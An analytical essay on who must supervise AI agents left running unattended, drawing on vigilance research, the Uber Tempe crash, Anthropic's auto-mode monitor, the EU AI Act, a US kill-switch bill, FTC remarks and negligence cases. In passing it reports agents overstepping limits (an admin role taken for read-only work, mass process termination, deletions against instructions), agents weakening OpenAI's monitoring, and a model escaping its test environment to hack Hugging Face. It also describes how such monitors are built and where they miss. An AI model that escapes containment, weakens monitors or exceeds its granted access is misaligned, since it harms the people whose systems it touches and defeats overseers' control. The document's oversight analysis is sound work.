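During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for signs of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies. In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts.

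Mackworth's test used a clock face with a single pointer that moved one step every second. About 12 times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. A standard session lasted two hours. In results Mackworth published in 1948, participants missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. Those who took a 30-minute break after the first half-hour recovered fully. A telephone call urging the participant to try harder also helped for a while.

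Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later studies have repeatedly found it but have not settled its cause. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe two main possibilities, which may both be true. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become more reluctant to report one unless they are sure. The right remedy for someone supervising an agent could depend on the cause. Someone who no longer notices that a command deletes live data probably needs a rest, while someone who notices but hesitates to interrupt may need clearer authority to stop the agent.

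*An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reports that the speed and size of the decline depend on the task, so half an hour is not a fixed limit. Network security analysts, who investigate long lists of automatic alerts, may have one of the closest existing jobs to watching agents. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as tedious and monotonous, with mostly false alerts.

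In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine. She cited Mackworth's finding that people can watch for rare events effectively for only about half an hour, and concluded that an automatic alarm would have to do the watching. That left the problem of who would notice if the alarm failed. Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skills they need when something goes wrong, so the most reliable systems may require the most training.

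### The Uber crash at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and was supposed to watch the road and take over if the automated system failed.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second at that point before emergency braking, partly to give the driver time to take over, and not to brake hard afterwards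 if the crash had become unavoidable.

Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 5 seconds later, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez's lawyers later gave a different account, saying that she was reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

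The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's maker, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras facing the drivers, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Uber should have known that distraction was a problem, because it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

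The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they become worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. It still named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight only as a contributing factor. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this conclusion "highly surprising" given what the NTSB accepted about human attention.

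The criminal law also treated Uber and Vasquez differently. In a March 2019 letter, the prosecutor Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that Polk's office did not explain why. In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

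Familiarity is a more plausible explanation than the vigilance decrement for why Vasquez put the programme on in Tempe. The programme was already playing when the car reached the public road, so attention that faded during the trip cannot explain her choice. She had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. An agent's operator might become complacent in the same way after 73 uneventful nights.

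### How people review agents

Reviewing a coding agent's work is often easier than Mackworth's test, because the agent stops and asks permission before it acts. But the reviewer still has to read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably safe, so a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness.

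An experiment described in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. By contrast, the small railway pilot study on alerter alarms found no sign of habituation.

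These results may overstate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and mistakes would not have affected them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automated monitor. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people tire of approving actions but wants more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims.

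If the software asked for approval of all 120 actions the weekend agent takes each hour, the reviewer would see 50 requests in 25 minutes. If it asked only about the 2 live changes an hour, reaching 50 requests would take 25 hours. The reviewer might then stay alert for longer, if the decline depends on the number of requests and not on the time spent waiting for them.

How carefully people review a request may also depend on what kind of request it is. Users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's coding agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may read plans more carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

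Many users have stopped approving each action. In Anthropic's February study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. This suggests they had moved from approving each action to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. But watching works only while someone is there to interrupt, so it does not help when the agent runs unattended overnight.

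### Is the duty to watch impossible to perform?

*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary by Htin in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology's Digest, argues that the law often asks too much of human supervisors. Rules such as the EU's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems, on the assumption that they can notice a failure and intervene. But people trust automation too readily and lose concentration when they have little to do, so they are least prepared to intervene when they are most likely to be needed.

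Htin argues that a regulator that requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. The supervisor then becomes a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for defects in the system's design. Htin's main example is Tempe, where the driver faced a criminal charge and the company reached a civil settlement.

The argument is more convincing as a criticism of how the authorities treated Uber than as a defence of Vasquez. Nobody can concentrate perfectly for hours, but negligence law requires only reasonable care, and a safety driver can avoid playing a television programme during a shift. The argument would have been much stronger if Vasquez had been looking at the road and had still missed Herzberg.

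Uber's changes after the crash also showed that the company could have made the job easier. It returned to two safety drivers per car and limited each person's time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds, and it kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB concluded that the second driver and the new cameras began to address the weaknesses in oversight.

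An agent's operator has similar options, but some are expensive. If two people took turns watching the weekend agent for half an hour at a time, to allow for Mackworth's results, the job would take 126 hours of staff time, more than three working weeks. Few firms would pay for that much staff time to supervise one agent over a weekend.

It would usually be easier to change what the person has to do than to have them concentrate for hours. An alarm can wake somebody when there is a real problem, though that person then has to understand the problem quickly. Limits outside the model, such as a spending cap, need no attention while they are working.

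If none of this makes the run safe enough, the firm can decide not to start it. The weekend agent's work could presumably wait until Monday, when people will be around. Human limits therefore do not give the firm much of an excuse. They are foreseeable, and relying on somebody to stay alert for 63 hours is a bad safeguard.

An employee told to watch the agent probably did not decide how many agents to run, which alarms to install or how long the shift would last. If they miss one dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones, blaming them alone would repeat the problem Htin describes. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for what they could control, such as leaving the desk without telling anyone, and the firm responsible for giving them a manageable job.

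Htin's proposals are broadly consistent with this approach. They would keep human oversight but require the firm using the system to design the supervisor's role around human abilities, including by training people for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their systems were robust, and both developers and firms using the systems would monitor and report failures after release. The proposals go beyond existing law in some respects, such as by presuming a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it showed that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk.

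### Automated monitors

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated monitor that checks every action blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the monitor missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 943, so routine human approval would have added less than one percentage point to the share blocked.

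Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the monitor. Software rules allow routine actions such as reading files. A second AI model checks riskier actions before they take effect, first quickly and then, if the quick check raises a concern, more carefully. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a dangerous action approved.

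That design also makes the monitor less dependent on the agent's visible reasoning, the text a model produces as it works through a task. Many other monitors read this text for signs of trouble, but it is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute.

The automated monitor has caught some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete others. This would have ended training jobs using hundreds of processors, but the monitor flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control.

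Real sessions provide weaker evidence that the monitor is safer than manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But many users chose their method, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

In the earlier tests, the monitor still missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

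Attackers may also find harmful commands that look ordinary. In an outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the company's newer models with planted instructions succeeded while the monitor was on. Willison doubts that any such monitor could stop an agent from following instructions to run a harmless-looking program that secretly steals data. This is another reason to restrict the data the agent can reach.

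### Why a person must still receive the alarm

Misunderstandings about consent are difficult for a monitor to resolve because the answer often depends on what the user meant. The user can settle the question in seconds if the alarm reaches them. Otherwise, the monitor must either block work the user wanted or risk allowing something they did not want.

If Anthropic's monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it refers the decision to a person. In the earlier version, if the agent was running with no way to ask anyone, the software ended the run. Like the penalty brake on a locomotive, this is a sensible response when nobody answers, but it could make long unattended runs impractical. The earlier monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, the weekend agent would reach its twentieth block after 5,000 actions, at about 11:40 on Sunday morning, even if it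 had done nothing wrong.

Someone on call could review the blocks and let the agent continue. They could also spot a pattern the monitor missed, such as 20 different attempts to reach the same customer database.

Somebody also has to respond if the monitor stops working, which could happen if an agent weakened it, as OpenAI's agents did. Like the remote link to a boiler, the monitor needs a separate check that raises an alarm when the monitor fails.

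The difficulty Bainbridge identified remains. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the company's coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the monitor than under the previous default, so the person who receives an alarm may know much less about the work than someone who had approved each step. The list of recent actions suggested for renewing permission would help if it also showed why the monitor blocked the agent. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

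An operator can test the monitor and the person on call together. On a disposable copy of the system, it could insert a dangerous command into an ordinary run, much as the research vendor did, without warning the person on call. The monitor should block the command, and the person should be able to explain what happened and decide whether the agent may continue.

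## What do AI laws already require of people who run agents?

A firm that tests its monitor and keeps somebody on call mostly does so by choice. The rules on forklifts, boilers and trains do not cover AI agents, and AI laws contain little about leaving an agent unattended. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules on human oversight will apply to some agents from December 2027. The United States has a bill on shutting down the most powerful AI systems, and a consumer protection regulator who thinks existing law should come first.

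### Which agents the AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. Or its developer may intend it for use in one of eight listed areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

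The duties for the listed areas apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed the duties to these dates, largely because the technical standards were late.

The coding agent in the weekend example probably falls outside the listed areas. If so, the firm could leave it unattended for 63 hours without breaching the oversight rules, even after 2027. If the same agent spent the weekend sorting job applications, it would be high-risk.

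This is awkward for general-purpose agents, because the developer may not know what an operator will use them for. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

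A developer's terms of use can affect who has which legal duties. An operator who changes an agent's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties as well. The original developer must normally help, for example by describing the agent's known failures and giving access for testing. But it need not help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent that way, so an operator who ignored such a term could have to meet the developer's duties without its help.

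Operators of any AI system, high-risk or not, must also support the "AI literacy" of the staff who run it. That duty has applied in some form since February 2025, but it does not set out when those staff must be present.

### What the developer must build

Article 14 of the Act binds developers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

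- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state".

The developer can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the operator to put in place.

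The words "in a safe state" matter for agents because a button that stopped an agent halfway through moving a customer database would probably not satisfy them.

But Article 14 requires only that people can oversee the system, not that anyone does. An agent running alone at 03:00 on Sunday could comply if a competent person could open its display, understand it and stop the agent. The article is more like a rule that forklifts must have brakes than one that operators must set them before walking away.

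Article 15 comes closer to requiring limiters. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may achieve this with redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". But a backup is only one possible method, whereas a boiler left unattended must have independent limiters.

### What the operator must do

Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A colleague who can read the agent's log but has no permission to stop the agent would not qualify.

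The operator must also use and monitor the system according to the developer's instructions. An operator with reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the developer and the authorities. The operator must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

It is less clear whether the operator must put the developer's oversight measures in place. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and that the monitoring duty requires little more than passive observation. A reasonable reply is that Article 26 also leaves operators free to organise their own resources for implementing the measures the developer has indicated, which seems to imply that they will implement them.

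On either reading, how often someone must check on an agent depends heavily on its developer. If the developer's instructions require a review of the agent's work every four hours, the operator has to comply, but the Act doesn't set an interval if the instructions leave it out. An industry body and a standards committee chose the 24-hour and 72-hour intervals for boilers. A company that sells agents partly on how long they can work alone has less reason to choose a short interval.

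Suppose the weekend firm's agent assesses 10 job applications an hour and emails a rejection to anyone it considers unsuitable. If it misreads the job requirements at 19:00 on Friday, it will have assessed 620 people against the wrong requirements by 09:00 on Monday. From December 2027, the firm would need a competent person with the authority to override those decisions. That person could correct the list on Monday morning if the agent had only ranked the applicants, but an apology would only partly reverse rejections that had already been sent.

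It is much less clear that the firm would break the law by not checking the agent until Monday. The operator must suspend use when it has reason to think there is a risk, and an operator that isn't checking may have no such reason. A regulator could reply that an operator that never checks is not monitoring, but if the instructions don't say how often to check, the regulator would have to argue about how often is enough.

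### Can anyone oversee an agent in this way?

Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 14 naively assumes both that a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and that stopping the system or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents can act faster than anyone can read and can start other agents. An automatic kill switch responds only to triggers that somebody anticipated, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Close oversight is also expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

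The PocketOS deletion supports this criticism, since nobody could have read and stopped a command in nine seconds. But the criticism is strongest against oversight by a person watching a screen with a stop button. Nobody can read a trading program's orders as it sends them either, so the law requires limits that act before each order and a way to cancel everything at once. A spending cap requires somebody to anticipate the type of harm, but not how the agent will cause it. The operator can also make many actions reversible in advance by delaying deletions or working in small batches.

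Article 14 could therefore work for many agents if regulators read "safe state" as requiring this kind of preparation. The text does not clearly require it, and no preparation would make it possible to fully undo a sent email or a leaked password.

A company that builds an agent product often buys the underlying model from another company, and it also needs to know how that model fails. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's disclosure rules too general to provide this information. A voluntary code of practice for the most capable models requires developers who follow it to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and it treats an ability to evade human oversight as one source of risk. The code does not discuss emergency stops. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but they cover stopping an agent less than the rules that are not yet in force.

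### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it, and the House recorded it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill binds nobody yet, and if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

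The bill would cover only companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product containing such a system. It must make that system available to others, for example through a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

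Few firms that only use agents would meet these conditions, and the weekend firm certainly would not, so the bill mainly regulates developers.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would have to consider the danger that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, too. The rules on ships' engines also account for the harm that stopping can do.

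The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. An incident that the developer or operator did not intend would count if it caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The definition also includes any interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, any concealment from a monitoring system, and any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these needs to cause damage, so a developer could have to file many reports. The case in which agents weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring might have qualified, and perhaps even the one in which an agent deleted Summer Yue's email.

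After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. Few other AI rules treat confirming a stop as a separate step. Disobeying an emergency order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

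Railways must test an alerter before a train leaves, but the bill does not expressly require companies to test the shutdown regularly. Its voluntary standards might recommend regular tests.

A shutdown by the developer would also affect operators who had done nothing wrong. If the government ordered a developer to stop a popular model at 02:00 on Saturday, every agent using it would stop, even mid-task. The notice might reach the weekend firm after its agent had stopped. The firm would need the same safe stopping state that it needs when permission lapses.

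The bill's sponsors argue that no current rule requires developers to keep a working ability to intervene. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill was partly a response to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### When the agent is only being tested

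The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agent got out of that environment. The company could reply that it was still conducting "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

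The AI Act has a similar problem because it exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If an agent escaped a simulated network, its developer could say they never chose to test in the real world. A regulator could answer that the agent reached real computers whose owners had not agreed to take part.

Neither text clearly settles the question, but the regulator's argument seems better where the agent has affected outsiders. Exemptions for testing make sense because a contained test endangers few people, and that reason no longer applies once the containment fails. An exemption that applied even then would also give developers less reason to check the containment before leaving a test running overnight.

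### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has argued that this power covers harm done through agents. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026), his position is that a business cannot pass its responsibility to the software it allows to act.

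Ferguson set this out at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said that when companies claimed to have lost control of an AI system, the audit trails later showed that it had done what somebody told it to do.

PocketOS does not fit that description well, because its agent broke written instructions. But Brinsa points out that the agent never went beyond the access available to it. People had created the token and left it where the agent could find it. In Brinsa's own example, an employee asks an agent that handles customer complaints only to draft a reply. But the firm has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the product's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If private information leaks, the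 employee's request accounts for very little of what went wrong.

Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision backs Ferguson's remarks. His record also suggests a narrower view than the headlines do. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable for selling a product that customers could misuse unless it knows or has reason to know that they will. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. In April 2026, Ferguson told lawmakers that the agency should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

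The agency has nevertheless begun to investigate. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the FTC plans to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the nonprofit that measures agents' time horizons. Both companies had used METR to investigate security incidents. The newspaper calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. It also reports that Ferguson suggested developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody.

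For operators, the most practical part of Ferguson's position concerns records. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan predicts that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Zweifel-Keegan calls this a "de facto federal standard", which is premature because the agency has not yet brought a case. But an operator who kept such logs could more easily show that somebody had prepared the agent properly before leaving it. Outside records, such as the bank's, would strengthen the evidence.

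The FTC could also enforce some private rules. In late September the leading AI companies agreed at the White House to establish voluntary standards, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the agency to act if they break their commitments. A developer that publicly promised an emergency stop but had no working one would run a similar risk. But the terms a developer imposes on its customers are mainly a matter between those two parties, and the usual penalty for an operator who ignores them is losing the account.

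Criminal law is harder to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony in which law professor Paul Ohm warned that the main US hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally gains access to a computer. An operator whose agent breaks into a system without being told to may not have had that intention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a broader concern among experts that existing US law may not cover rogue agents, even though the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe.

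State law fills only part of this gap. California's AB 316 stops an operator from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it sets no rules for supervising one. Some state AI laws also face federal opposition. In a proposed policy statement, open for comment until 31 July 2026, the FTC argued that federal law overrides a statute like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The FTC objected that Colorado appeared to be forcing companies to alter what their models produce. That objection has little to do with supervision, so it might not apply to a state law requiring somebody to check on an agent.

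### How these texts compare with machinery rules

Two of the machinery rules make useful comparisons, because they cover equipment that works without constant human control.

| Text | Says when a machine is unattended? | Sets an interval? | Requires a stop that works? | Names a responsible person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British boiler guidance | Yes, through five levels of supervision | Yes, up to 72 hours between visits | Yes, with regular tests | Yes, a competent boiler operator |
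| EU rules on trading programs | Not needed, since somebody must always monitor | Monitoring is continuous, with alerts within five seconds | Yes, for all unexecuted orders | Yes, the trader in charge and a separate risk control function |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Only if the developer's instructions do | Yes, ending in a safe state | Yes, people the operator assigns |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | No | No | Yes, for the largest developers | No, it binds the company |
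| FTC chairman's statements | No | No | No | No, they concern companies |

The AI texts are strongest on the requirement for a stop. The AI Act requires one that the person overseeing a particular system can use. The bill gives the stop to the developer, who may know nothing about what a customer's agent is doing at the time. An operator needs the kind the AI Act requires far more often. A procedure that switched off the model for everyone would not have helped Summer Yue, for example.

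The AI Act also covers the responsible person fairly well. It requires competence, training and authority, which is close to the standard in the boiler guidance. But the Act has no equivalent of the rule that a boiler operator must be within five minutes of the boiler or visit it every day. A firm could assign a well-trained person who is unavailable for the first eleven hours of the agent's run.

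Unlike the forklift and engine-room rules, none of the AI texts sets out steps that an operator must take before leaving an agent unattended, even for high-risk uses. One explanation is that legislators wrote the AI Act before agents were widely used. They were mostly thinking of systems that recommend something for a person to accept or reject, and such systems do little while the person is away.

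Technical standards could add the missing detail without a new statute. European standards bodies are drafting standards for high-risk systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues expected by the end of 2026. These could include rules like those in the European boiler standard's annex on unattended running. However, most members of the committee drafting the AI standards come from industry, and a company that sells long-running agents may not want to propose a limit on how long they can run. Any limit the committee did adopt would still not cover the weekend coding agent, because it is not high-risk.

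## When is it negligent to leave an agent running alone?

No AI law sets a check-in interval for the weekend firm's coding agent, so anyone the agent harms would have to rely mainly on contract or negligence law. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether a reasonable firm would have left the agent alone for 63 hours. American judges have faced much the same question about barges left unattended.

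### An empty barge in New York Harbor

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour at a Manhattan pier. Its attendant, or bargee, went ashore at 17:00 on 3 January 1944. At about 14:00 the next day, two men from a tug badly adjusted the lines that held the *Anna C* and five other barges to the pier. All six broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the bargee had been away for 21 hours and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak, so the barge sank.

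The companies operating the tug argued that the barge's owner, Conners Marine, was partly to blame for leaving no one aboard. Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions and found no general rule on absent bargees. His own court had found fault when a bargee went ashore for breakfast, but not when another was away from 9:00 to 13:30. It had also found fault when a bargee was away over a Sunday, because his vessel was tied to a tanker that might have to cast it off at any time.

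Hand thought there could be no general rule because an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the loss if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take precautions and:

B < P × L

Lawyers call this the Hand formula, but Hand applied it by looking at the circumstances and put no numbers into it. Tugs were constantly moving barges around that part of the harbour, the January days were short and wartime traffic was heavy, so careless work was quite likely. Hand accepted that a bargee must sometimes go ashore, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But this bargee had invented a story to explain his absence, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse.

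The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. Tying the barge up properly was not always enough. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and suggested that leaving a barge empty overnight would not be negligent if that was the custom of the harbour.

Working hours mattered in the harbour because that was when tugs moved the barges, and nights were fairly quiet. The agent works just as fast at 03:00 as at noon, so it may not help the weekend firm much that all 63 hours fall outside its office hours. The lighter left over a Sunday seems a closer match, because its bargee could not know when trouble would come.

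The court also separated the harm the bargee could have prevented from the rest. It thought the tug's men would have ignored any protest he made about the lines, so his absence did not cause the collision, and Conners recovered in full for that damage. But he could have noticed the leak and called for help, so Conners bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

The same division would matter for an agent. Suppose the weekend firm should have made 12 evenly spaced checks, the first at about 22:50 on Friday. If the agent misread its instructions at 19:00, it would have made about 8 mistaken changes before the first check could have caught the error. The missing checks would account for the other 116. In the PocketOS case, the lack of a watcher probably caused none of the initial loss, so a claim would have to focus on the token somebody left where the agent could find it.

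### When nobody else takes the precaution

The weekend firm might argue that its competitors also leave agents running over the weekend. Hand dealt with a similar argument 15 years before the *Anna C* case.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. The only sets aboard were the masters' own, and the tugs' owner did not supervise those sets. With a working receiver, the masters would have heard an evening forecast of stronger winds and should have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater.

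Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. In the passage Whitney reproduces in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. A reliable receiver cost little and greatly protected the barges. Since some owners thought radios necessary, he was willing to say they were right and the others too slack.

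Several precautions for agents, such as expiring credentials, spending caps and delayed deletion, are also cheap and already used by some operators. An operator who omits them could hardly defend itself by showing that many others do the same. An operator with no safeguards at all might also fall short of common practice, since about 80% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard.

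Custom still counts as evidence, and it should count for more when the missing precaution is expensive. A firm that did not pay somebody to watch its agent all night could reasonably point out that almost no firm does. Its case would be much weaker if its only alarm was an untested script that an employee had written for personal use, like the tug masters' own radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

### When somebody has broken a safety rule

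A claimant has an easier case if the operator broke a safety statute or regulation. In most US states, breaking one without a good excuse is negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the rule was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the claimant. The D.C. Circuit took this approach to the unlocked truck in *Ross v. Hartman*. In other states, a breach is only evidence of negligence, which the jury weighs with the other evidence.

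A claimant who shows that a safety rule was broken does not have to prove that the precaution was worth taking, because the legislature or regulator has already weighed its burden against the risk. If a rule requires trucks to be locked, for example, nobody has to prove how likely a thief was to take an unlocked one. Following the rule does not by itself prove reasonable care, because most safety rules are minimum requirements, and a court may find that a reasonable person would have done more.

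The machinery rules do not currently cover AI agents, so they help very little in deciding when it is negligent to leave one running alone. From December 2027, an EU firm that uses an agent to sort job applications could breach the AI Act by assigning oversight to someone who lacks the authority to intervene. National law would determine how much that breach helped a rejected applicant claim damages.

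A firm's own rules can also become evidence. If its policy requires a check every four hours and nobody checks for 63 hours, a claimant will argue that the firm thought four hours reasonable. This argument is not conclusive, since a firm may choose to be more careful than the law requires, but the firm would have difficulty explaining the gap.

### Working through the weekend example

As a hypothetical example of the Hand formula, suppose the weekend firm could make 12 checks of 15 minutes each, and the person checking costs $100 an hour. The checks would take three hours and cost $300. Without them, the agent has a 1% chance of causing a customer to lose $200,000. The checks would reduce that chance to 0.2%.

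The expected harm is then $2,000 without the checks and $400 with them. The checks cost $300 and prevent $1,600 of expected harm, so the firm would be negligent to skip them. If the possible loss were only $20,000, the checks would prevent $160 of expected harm, and the firm could reasonably skip them.

| Possible loss | Expected harm without checks | Expected harm with checks | Harm prevented | Negligent to skip $300 of checks? |
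|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200 | $40 | $160 | No |
| $37,500 | $375 | $75 | $300 | Break-even |
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $400 | $1,600 | Yes |

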